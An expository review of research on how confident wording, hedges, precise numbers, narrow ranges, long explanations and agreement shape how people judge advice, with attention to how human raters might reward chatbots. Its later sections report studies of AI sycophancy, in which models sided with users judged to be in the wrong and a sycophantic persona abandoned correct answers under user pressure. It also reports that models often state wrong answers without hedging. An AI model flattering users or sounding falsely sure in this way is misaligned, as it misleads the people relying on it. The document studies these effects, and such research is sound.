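Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that high confidence can make a forecaster seem less expert. They gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert. This held both when people evaluated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, in areas including finance, product performance and sport.

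Hiring reflective raters may not be enough to keep a developer's ratings from favoring overconfident advice. The reversal disappeared when the situation seemed highly certain, and a rater may think that a question about tax law or geography has a certain answer. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition, seemed to prefer the overconfident advisor more than other students did. Enjoying thought is different from checking one's first impression, so both results can be true, but they make it risky to assume that overconfidence doesn't sway clever or thoughtful raters.

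Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A forecaster who varied his confidence more could seem more expert even if his average confidence fell. This makes sense, because an advisor who is always 90% sure gives no hint of which predictions to worry about. A regular user of a chatbot could notice such a pattern over time, but a rater comparing two answers to a single question has almost no chance to.

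### How much a chatbot's hedges reveal

A hedge is wording that expresses doubt, such as "I think" or "might". *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the hedges that AI models produce without being asked predict their mistakes. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each question had a complete version and one with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers scored the answers for correctness and doubt.

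The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". Most of the other unhedged wrong answers were plain statements or had mild qualifications such as "generally".

To summarise how well hedging separates right from wrong, the researchers used a measure called AUROC. Suppose someone picks one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guesses that the more doubtful one is wrong, tossing a coin if they sound equally sure. The AUROC is the chance that this guess is correct, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the figures above, and counting answers only as hedged or unhedged:

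- The wrong answer has a hedge and the right one has none in 0.247 × 0.889, or about 22% of pairs.
- The right answer has a hedge and the wrong one has none in 0.111 × 0.753, or about 8%.
- The remaining 70% are ties, and the coin gets half of them right.

This adds up to about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues, who also distinguished emphatic answers from plain ones, report 0.56. The same test gave 0.70 for the invented chatbot in the first section.

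Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers and about 44% for all attempted answers. Readers should therefore be noticeably more careful when they see a hedge, but they can infer very little from its absence.

When a question lacked a crucial detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise answered anyway. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. The models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3% against 22.3%), and that difference could be due to chance.

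These figures may not apply to the best chatbots. Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting. They also told every model to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Even among the five models tested, the share of wrong answers given without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

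### How people respond to confident and hedged AI answers

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) isolated the effect of tone by hiding the AI's answer. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". They decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each participant did half the task in English.

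People relied on replies with strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They generally relied less on hedged replies. They relied even more on replies with plain openings, such as "The answer is…", than on strongly confident ones. This makes the results of Sadi and colleagues more troubling, because most of the wrong answers they found were plain statements.

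The title says that people "overrely", but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that tone matters. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often a model's confident answers were wrong. For GPT-4o in English, that is 66% × 11%, or about 7.5%. If confident answers are right 89% of the time, relying on two thirds of them doesn't look reckless, unless mistakes are serious or looking things up is very easy. The error rates also come from a different set of questions, and from models released in 2024. The figures for people's reliance are probably less out of date.

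The Japanese results show that the effect of a hedge depends on what readers are used to. Japanese speakers hedge a great deal, and so did GPT-4o when it wrote in Japanese. But the same bilingual participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Perhaps readers start to take hedges as politeness when they see them everywhere. If so, making a chatbot hedge much more in English might gradually lead its users to stop noticing the hedges.

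#### Hedges in the right places

Making people trust hedged answers less is useful only if the hedged answers are the wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI which pieces to place, and the AI chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces. The 210 participants read these exchanges from the person's side. For each move, they judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece, then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the intended piece only about 36% of the time.

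Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The description plus hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
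| The original message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78.3% to 36.4% in the best hedged version. Only about half of that fall came from the hedging, and the other half came from the precise description, which let people compare the piece with their instruction. The description did not change how confident the AI sounded, so people were checking the content, not just reacting to the tone.

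The hedges helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding them to the description cut acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points and of right moves by only about 5. A general loss of trust would have lowered both by similar amounts. The evidence for this extra benefit is moderate, because the gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers' strictest correction.

However, no real chatbot could have produced those hedges. The researchers knew which moves were wrong and put hedges on about half of them, and on none of the right ones. In the version that a developer could actually build, they asked the model for the probability $p_i$ that each piece was the intended one, and calculated the entropy:

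$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one piece and rises as the model spreads its probability over more pieces. The researchers added a hedge whenever entropy exceeded 1.34, which is about the value for an even split between four pieces.

Of these 42 hedges, 29 (69%) fell on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of the moves were wrong. The model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this experiment, although they had reached 0.65 over a larger set of moves.

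People still believed the hedges. Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% when the AI hedged on a right move, and from 57% to 41% when it hedged on a wrong one. The hedges mostly made people warier, at least as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Discrimination between right and wrong moves was 10 points, lower than the 21.5 points with a description and no hedges, though that difference could be due to chance.

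Part of the problem is that models can be confident when they are wrong. In a separate test, Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that closely resembled the intended one. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy barely changed. The models often settled on a wrong piece with almost as much certainty as they had given the right one, rather than dividing their probability among the similar pieces. Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty will be missing from mistakes like these, and their absence may itself reassure people. In the experiment, participants accepted the wrong moves that the model's hedges missed 62% of the time, compared with 56% when they saw the same moves in the version without hedges. The increase is small and may be chance, but it is what one would expect if people had started to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign that a move was right.

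## Specific, precise and detailed advice

An answer can sound well informed without any confident wording. If someone asks how far apart two cities are, "366 km" sounds better informed than "400 km", and "between 350 and 380 km" sounds better informed than "between 200 and 600 km". An answer that also explains the route may sound better still. The precision of a number, the narrowness of a range and the amount of detail often occur together, but they are different features. For example, "366 km, give or take 150" combines a precise number with a wide range, and a long explanation can end in "roughly 400 km".

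### Precise numbers

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) ran two experiments on precise numbers. In the first, people read answers that others had supposedly given to geography questions and judged how confident those others were. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, they judged people to be more confident when their answers had more digits, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21. In the second, 163 people played a price-guessing game and saw suggestions, such as $60 or $63, from members of an audience. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that the players then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had given more precise figures.

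Schultze and Loschelder (2021), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested whether precision also changes how far people move towards advice. They compared two predictions, that more precise advice would always have at least as much influence as less precise advice, and that very precise advice would backfire because it looked absurd. The results from 195 participants fitted the first prediction, although not every increase in precision added influence. People who thought the advice was better also used it more, and this opinion statistically accounted for the effect of precision. The researchers didn't manipulate the opinion, so they couldn't show that it caused people to use the advice.

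Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures, and that precision gave information about accuracy beyond the confidence people stated. This may be because people tend to round a distance they only half remember. A chatbot might not round when it is unsure, so the precision of its estimates could be a much weaker sign of accuracy.

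People may also interpret precise numbers differently when they come from a computer. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75 and asked what the shop had paid for it. When the price came from the shop, people estimated the shop's cost at $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one, so the precise price influenced their estimates more. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the prices of several shops, the two differences were about the same, at $7.60 and $8.10.

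Zhang and Schwarz explain this through the norms of conversation. A person who mentions the 75 cents presumably has a reason to, while a program prints whatever it calculates. It is hard to say whether a chatbot is more like the person or the program. The program in the experiment displayed "Fetching price data and calculating". A chatbot, however, writes in sentences and seems to choose how precise to be, saying "about 370 km" in one answer and "366 km" in the next. If readers see this as a choice, the precision effect probably carries over to chatbots.

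### Narrow ranges and near misses

Ranges involve a trade-off. A wide range is more likely to contain the truth, but it tells the reader less. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates and found that a simple sum described their preferences. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the formula as

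$$L = \frac{|t - m|}{g} + \alpha \ln(g)$$

Here $t$ is the true value, $m$ is the midpoint of the range and $g$ is its width. The first term measures the error relative to the precision the advisor claimed. The second is a penalty for vagueness, weighted by $\alpha$, which Yaniv and Foster estimated at 0.74. People prefer the estimate with the lower $L$.

In one of the 1995 studies, which Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe again, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. They also learned the right answer, which was 159. The formula scores the estimates like this:

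| | 140–150 | 50–300 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 145 | 175 |
| Width | 10 | 250 |
| Error divided by width | 1.40 | 0.06 |
| Penalty for vagueness | 1.70 | 4.09 |
| $L$ | 3.10 | 4.15 |

The narrow range gets the better score even though it misses the truth, and 90% of the participants preferred it. But the formula doesn't always favour narrow ranges. The midpoints of 120–140 and 130–132 are about equally far from the true number, 159, yet the second range scores worse (14.5 against 3.7) because its advisor claimed to know the number almost exactly.

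The formula does not reward a range for containing the true value, but people may care about this. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students how much they would pay for various forecasts of a share price. When the reference forecast cost $30, the students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final price, apart from the effects of width and relative error. The sample was small and the purchases were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people can tolerate a near miss, as in the United Nations example, and still care whether the range is right.

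#### When the preference is reasonable

Someone who wants to know roughly how many countries belong to the United Nations learns more from "140 to 150" than from "50 to 300". In a blog post, Mandelkern and a co-author defend narrow guesses on similar grounds. When someone asks who will win a party's nomination, naming one candidate is more useful than naming two, although two names are more likely to include the winner.

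Yaniv and Foster suggest reading a range as a hint about the likely size of the error, not as a guarantee that the truth lies inside. In their three 1997 studies, people tended to make larger errors on questions where they gave wider ranges, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. But when the researchers asked for ranges that were 95% certain to contain the answer, only 43% of the ranges did.

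The typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Someone who had put the population of the United States between 200 and 260 million would have had to give a range from below zero to 740 million, which no one would find helpful as advice.

A nearly correct answer is much less useful when the decision depends on a threshold. Anna, the condo owner, stops qualifying for her tax exclusion around the end of August 2027. If an advisor told her it would happen in October or November, he would be nearly right, but she could lose the exclusion by selling in September. "Some time in the second half of 2027" is vaguer, but it includes the deadline, and a careful person would sell before July.

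The preference also makes more sense for people who eventually learn the truth. Suppose an advisor's midpoints are typically wrong by an amount $e$. His average score is then $e/g + \alpha \ln(g)$, which is lowest when

$$g = \frac{e}{\alpha} \approx 1.35\,e$$

An advisor who is typically wrong by 20 should therefore give a range about 27 wide. With a narrower range, the increase in relative error would outweigh the gain in informativeness. But this assumes that the listener will see the error. A rater who can't check the answer doesn't know $t$, so she can't calculate the first term. If she goes by the second term alone, she will always prefer the narrower range, however little the advisor knows.

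Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an advisor for being informative as soon as he speaks, but can reward him for accuracy only later, when the truth comes out. A rater who never learns the outcome therefore can't reward accuracy.

Human advisors already tend to be too precise. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer questions, and found that those who knew little often gave more precise answers than their own confidence supported. When they could answer "don't know", they no longer had to choose between an answer they doubted and one too vague to be worth giving. A chatbot trained on ratings can avoid that choice in the same way only if raters don't mark down "I don't know".

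### Competition for clients

Advisors who depend on being chosen have another reason to sound exact. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisors sold their advice. They were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competition made them more overconfident. This happened even when the advisors differed in quality.

Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, which reposts a New Scientist article, describes Moore's experiment. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. The advisors assigned probabilities to ranges of weight. In Ariely's example, an advisor sees a 70% chance that someone weighs between 170 and 179 pounds and divides the rest among other ranges. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each advisor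 was but not which weights the advisor favoured, so they had to choose based on the advisors' confidence and their records in earlier rounds.

More confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start, and advice became more precise over the rounds. Buyers began to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but confidence influenced their choices more. When each buyer had only one advisor and could only take or leave the advice, it no longer became more precise over the rounds.

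When developers collect ratings, a rater who picks the better of two answers is somewhat like the buyer with several sellers, while one who scores a single answer is more like the buyer with one. Side-by-side comparisons might therefore reward false precision more than single scores do, which would be worth testing. The analogy is loose, since raters see the whole answer and Moore's buyers saw only how sure the advisor was.

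### A range beside a best guess

In the 12 studies by Gaertig and Simmons described in the previous section, giving an honest range tended to make advice slightly more persuasive, although a liking for narrow ranges might suggest the opposite. The effect was typically about three percentage points. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, the share who followed the advice rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. In a study of deaths from COVID-19, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52.

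The width of the range made little difference. In the last study, people guessed how others had answered a survey, for example how many out of 100 preferred politics to sports. They chose the advisor's guess 34.8% of the time when it came without a range, 40.6% with a range that had a 75% chance of containing the answer, and 40.8% with a wider 95% range.

These results fit with Yaniv and Foster's because the advisors always gave a best guess too. Someone who reads "45 points, with a 75% chance of between 30 and 60" still gets the specific estimate. In the United Nations example, people who chose the wide range had to give up the more specific estimate. An advisor who wants to be honest without sounding useless can give both a best guess and a range.

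A range doesn't seem to help people tell good advice from bad, however. In one study, some participants got sound baseball forecasts and others got forecasts with random errors added. All participants first saw how their source had done on recent games, and they followed the sound forecasts about eight points more often. Adding a range didn't widen that gap, so people seem to have judged quality from the source's record.

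### Longer explanations

Most chatbot answers contain more explanation than numbers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how explanations affect people's confidence that an answer is right. They compared this with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the answer internally. Users normally don't see that probability.

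The calibration gap is the difference between how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well readers' confidence in the model matches that accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives its answers an average probability of 60%, while readers think it is right 80% of the time. Readers overestimate the model's accuracy by 20 points, although the model's own average is correct.

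The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and its readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC from the previous section can measure it. If the model's AUROC is 0.75 and the readers' is 0.60, the model has information about its mistakes that its explanations leave out. A reader who gave every answer a 60% chance of being right could have no calibration gap but still have a large discrimination gap.

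The experiments used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. For the exam questions, the model first picked an answer and the researchers then asked it to explain its choice, so the explanation supported that choice whether or not the answer was right. In total, 301 people read explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

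People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The error was this large partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on easier questions would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because a reader can separate right answers from wrong ones without knowing how many of each there are.

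A second set of experiments varied how long the explanation was and how confident it sounded, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is good evidence that length itself is persuasive, but weaker evidence about whether long answers are more accurate in everyday use, where a model may work out its answer as it writes.

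Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the model's own confidence, opening with doubt when that confidence was low and with certainty when it was high. Matching the wording in this way can only pass on information that the model's confidence contains. In the puzzle game in the previous section, hedges based on the model's stated probabilities did not help, but those probabilities contained almost no information about which moves were wrong.

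Detail can also help people judge advice. In the same puzzle game, people could check a precise description, and it helped them reject wrong moves. But most of the people in Steyvers's exam experiments had no expertise in the subjects, so they could check little of what a longer explanation said. An explanation helps readers catch mistakes if it contains something they can compare with what they already know.

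### When vagueness sounds expert

Abstract wording can also seem expert, as Kämmer and colleagues noted in their review, so the more specific answer is not always more convincing. Someone who tells a friend to "take the job that keeps the most options open" may sound wiser than someone who lists salaries and commuting times. Perhaps people take precise figures as a sign that the speaker has studied this case, but assume that abstract advice draws on many others like it.

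The effect of precision also depends on whether the detail is relevant. In another experiment by Zhang and Schwarz, some people read that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy made 50% of his shots, and others read that he made 50.2%. The extra digit raised estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3%, but had no detectable effect on estimates for the player ranked 108th. *Context, precision, and social perception*, a linguistic study of how people describe quantities such as the length of a 49-minute trip, found that the impression speakers make by using exact or approximate numbers also depends on the setting.

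### Rating an answer and using it

These experiments measured different things, and only some of them come close to rating.

| Feature | Source | What participants did | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise number | Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues | Judged confidence; chose advisors | Rating |
| Precise number | Schultze and Loschelder | Revised their estimates; judged quality | Both |
| Precise number | Zhang and Schwarz | Estimated a related quantity | Uptake |
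| Narrow range | Yaniv and Foster | Ranked estimates | Rating |
| Concentrated forecast | Radzevick and Moore | Bought advice | Choice of advisor |
| Range beside a best guess | Gaertig and Simmons | Chose a forecast or revised their own | Uptake |
| Longer explanation | Steyvers and colleagues | Estimated the chance that an answer was right | Rating |
| Abstract wording | Kämmer and colleagues | Used the advice | Uptake |

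The evidence on ratings is strongest for precise numbers and longer explanations, because in both cases people judged quality or correctness without knowing the truth. Yaniv and Foster's participants also gave a kind of rating, but in the United Nations example they saw the right answer first, which raters usually don't. Giving a range beside a best guess increased uptake by about three points, but it may not increase ratings.

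None of these experiments asked people to choose between two complete chatbot answers. Steyvers's participants judged only whether an answer was correct, while a rater may also consider how pleasant it is to read. She might think a long answer is more likely to be right but still prefer a short one because she has many more to rate.

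## Agreement with what the person already thinks

The same answer can confirm one reader's opinion and contradict another's, whereas confident wording and precise figures look the same to every reader. Under some conditions, agreement is good evidence that an advisor knows the subject, so people who prefer advice that agrees with them are not necessarily being vain.

### Why agreement can be evidence

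Suppose a judge answers many two-way questions, such as whether an event happened before or after 1950, and is right with probability $p$. An advisor answers them independently and is right with probability $a$. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

The judge can pick out the better of two advisors by counting how often each agrees with her, even if she never sees a correct answer. If she is right 70% of the time, an advisor who is right 80% of the time agrees with her on 62% of questions (both are right on 56% and both are wrong on 6%). An advisor who is right 60% of the time agrees with her on 54%.

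However, the count is a crude guide. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) point out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that it understates an advisor's accuracy unless the judge is never wrong. Here, where the judge is right 70% of the time, an advisor who is right 80% of the time appears to be right only 62% of the time. The count also becomes less informative as the judge's own accuracy, $p$, falls. Each extra percentage point of advisor accuracy adds $2p-1$ points of agreement, which is 0.4 for this judge and zero for one who is guessing. Someone who is usually wrong about a subject, perhaps because of a popular misconception, will agree least with the best advisors.

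All this assumes that the judge and the advisor make their mistakes independently. The table shows what can happen when they don't, for a judge who gets seven questions out of ten right. Pescetelli and Yeung used the first two advisor profiles in an experiment, and the third is an extreme case added for comparison.

| Advisor | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Agreement | Accuracy |
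|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes different mistakes | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Makes the same mistakes | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Repeats her answer | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 70% |

A person who judges advisors by how much they agree with her can rank the best one last. A colleague who reads the same newspapers may make the same mistakes she does. A chatbot may too, if its training text contains the misconceptions she grew up with. It can also nearly repeat her answer if her question reveals what she thinks.

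### Choosing between accuracy and agreement

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine online experiments on how people choose between advisors, with 360 participants after exclusions. Participants first answered questions with help from two computer-generated advisors, one at a time, and then chose which one to hear from on each new question. In the dots task, they judged which of two boxes, shown for 0.3 seconds, contained more dots. In the dates task, they estimated when twentieth-century events happened. In three of the experiments, participants received outcome feedback while getting to know the advisors.

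The table shows how often they chose the advisor named first in each row. An asterisk marks results that did not differ significantly from 50%.

| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46%* | 51%* | 17% |

Without feedback, people could tell the more accurate advisor from the less accurate one in the dots task but not in the dates task. The agreement formula suggests why. Participants were right about 71% of the time on dots and 59% on dates, so the more accurate advisor agreed with them about 8 percentage points more often than the other advisor on dots, but only 4 points more often on dates. They also saw each advisor on 60 dots questions but only 15 dates questions. By a rough calculation, the more accurate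 advisor would have agreed more often than the other with about 83% of participants in the dots task, but with only 58% in the dates task. Many people who counted agreements on dates would have picked the wrong advisor by chance.

When the advisors differed mainly in how often they agreed with participants, people who got no feedback preferred the one who agreed with them more. In the dots task, both advisors were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with participants on 77% of questions and the other on 52%. In the dates task, outcome feedback seemed to remove this preference, although the difference between the groups with and without feedback could be due to chance.

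The results in the last row surprised the researchers. In the dots task, the agreeing advisor endorsed the participant's answer 80% of the time and was right 63% of the time, while the accurate advisor endorsed it 63% of the time and was right 80% of the time. If people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, participants should have chosen the agreeing advisor more often. On average they favored neither, because individual preferences ranged from always choosing one advisor to always choosing the other. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some people may value accuracy and others agreement. They also wonder whether participants became suspicious when an advisor endorsed the participants' near-guesses.

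When people received feedback, they chose the agreeing advisor only 17% of the time. In the dates task, while people were getting to know the advisors, the accurate advisor's help reduced their average error by 9.7 years, and the agreeing advisor's help reduced it by 1.5 years.

People without feedback split evenly between the agreeing advisor and the accurate one. It is mildly reassuring that they did not prefer the agreeing advisor, but a developer would want ratings to favour the accurate one. If raters chose between answers in this way, the reward model would give the two advisors about the same reward, despite a large difference in accuracy.

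### Agreement and ratings of competence

Jaquiery and Yeung's participants chose which advisor to hear from, which is not quite the same as rating one. Pescetelli and Yeung collected ratings in one experiment, where 46 people did the dots task with four advisors. Each advisor was right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. After every second block of questions, participants rated each advisor on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness.

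Participants without feedback gave higher ratings to advisors who agreed with them more, and the advisors' accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but participants still rated agreeing advisors somewhat higher than equally accurate advisors who agreed less.

The researchers also measured influence, or how far participants shifted their answers and confidence after hearing the advice. Even without feedback, accurate advisors had slightly more influence than inaccurate ones, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05). Participants may therefore have picked up on differences in accuracy that their ratings didn't reflect. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that when participants were asked for an explicit opinion, they used the feature they found easiest to notice.

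In a further experiment, all the advisors were equally accurate and equally likely to agree, and differed only in when they agreed. Without feedback, people rated highest an advisor who tended to agree when they were already sure. This makes sense if people use their own confidence in place of feedback, since someone who contradicts them when they are certain is probably wrong. With feedback, they rated that advisor lowest and preferred one who more often agreed when they were right but unsure. They presumably learned more from that advisor, because they needed support less when they were sure. These experiments had only about two dozen people in each feedback group, and not all the differences between individual advisors were significant.

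### Advice at a middling distance

Early work by Yaniv (2004) found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first estimate, as one might expect if they simply wanted to hear their own opinion. However, he sorted advice into three broad bands of distance, which could hide what happened when advice was very close to the first estimate.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, used finer steps. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and then saw advice, supposedly from a person who had ranked seventh out of 100. In fact, a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%. As the difference between the advice and the student's estimate grew, the weight students gave the advice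 rose steeply, peaked at a middling difference, and then slowly declined. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in food, produced much the same curve.

When the advice was only 5% away from their own estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. Each time they did, they scored a weight of zero on the advice, however highly they thought of the advisor. They may reasonably have felt that the two answers were the same, so the score doesn't mean that people dislike advice that agrees with them.

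Students moved further in kilometres as the advice got further away, even though the weight they gave it declined at long distances. The weight is a share of the distance between the two estimates, so it can fall even when people move further. For example, a person who moves 60 km towards advice 150 km away has a weight of 0.4, and one who moves 90 km towards advice 300 km away has a weight of 0.3. So people do let contrary advice change their minds, but these experiments don't show how they would have rated it.

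### More confidence, same accuracy

Students in Schultze's experiments also became more confident in their estimates after hearing advice close to their own view. In the first experiment, this effect was gone when the advice was 35% to 40% away from their estimate. Soll and colleagues report a similar pattern in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*. When a good advisor largely agreed with people, their estimates and accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose significantly. Most people are already overconfident, so advice that agrees with them can make this worse.

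Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on whether the advisor makes the same mistakes as the judge. The judge in the earlier table is right on 70% of all questions. When the advisor who makes different mistakes agrees with her, she is right in 5.5 cases out of 6, or 92%, so she should feel much surer. When the advisor who makes the same mistakes agrees, she is right in 5.5 cases out of 8, or 69%, so she should feel no surer. The same is true when an advisor repeats whatever she says. On any one question, though, agreement from all three would look the same to her. If she mistakes repetition for an independent opinion, she could be about 90% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time.

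### When several AIs agree

A person who doubts one chatbot can ask another, and agreement between the two has the same strengths and weaknesses. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) showed people in Japan predictions from one, three or five AI advisors, each right in 70% of cases. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again.

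People made more accurate decisions with three advisors than with one in the income and dating tasks, but not significantly so in the reoffending task. Five advisors gave no further benefit. People were far more willing to change their answer when all three advisors opposed it than when only two did. In the income task, they switched 84% of the time when all three disagreed with them and 44% when two did.

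The advisors were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many of their mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, a unanimous panel of three would have been right about 93% of the time, and people would have done well to follow it. When participants had the right answer on the income task and the whole panel was wrong, they kept their answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one advisor dissented from the wrong majority. The same pattern appeared in the other two tasks. Unanimity also made people more likely to correct their own mistakes, so it increased their reliance on both good and bad advice.

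### Experiments with sycophantic AI

Sycophancy means endorsing what the user believes or wants even when it is wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. The models sided with the writer of a Reddit post 51% of the time when forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers tested the models in 2025, and current models may behave differently.

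They also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from that forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those who got support felt 43% and 62% more in the right than those who did not in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 21% and 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the imagined disputes, and 10% less willing in the real ones.

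Participants in one imagined-dispute experiment and in the live chats rated the quality of the supportive AI's answers 9% higher, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In both, they were also 13% more willing to use that AI again and trusted it 6% to 9% more.

These figures don't measure a preference for agreement alone. In the live chats, the comparison AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared an AI that always took the user's side with one that always condemned the user, with nothing in between. Given that contrast, a 9% difference in rated quality is rather small. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right afterward may have been correct. The effect on judgment is easier to call harmful in the imagined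 disputes, where forum members had found the person at fault.

#### A reward for agreeing or a penalty for disagreeing

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth was the model's default. In one study, 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

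Participants rated the accuracy-first persona below the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. But neither sycophantic persona got significantly higher ratings than the default. People seem to have penalised a lack of agreement but not rewarded extra agreement. However, the default was already quite agreeable. In tests using opinion questions with two possible answers, it chose the one matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, when a neutral model would average 50%. That may already have been enough agreement to get most of the ratings benefit.

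The paper's title refers to a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first persona finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic persona 9%. The raters never saw these mistakes, because they were discussing policy questions with no agreed answer. The rating experiment therefore can't show that they would prefer an AI that gets facts wrong. It also didn't vary agreement separately from tone, and the accuracy-first persona may simply have sounded colder.

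In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people also trusted a chatbot that opposed their opinion significantly less (average rating 4.56) than one that reinforced it (5.17) or one that presented a balanced view (5.49). If this holds more widely, a chatbot can avoid taking the user's side without losing much approval, provided it doesn't always argue the opposite case.

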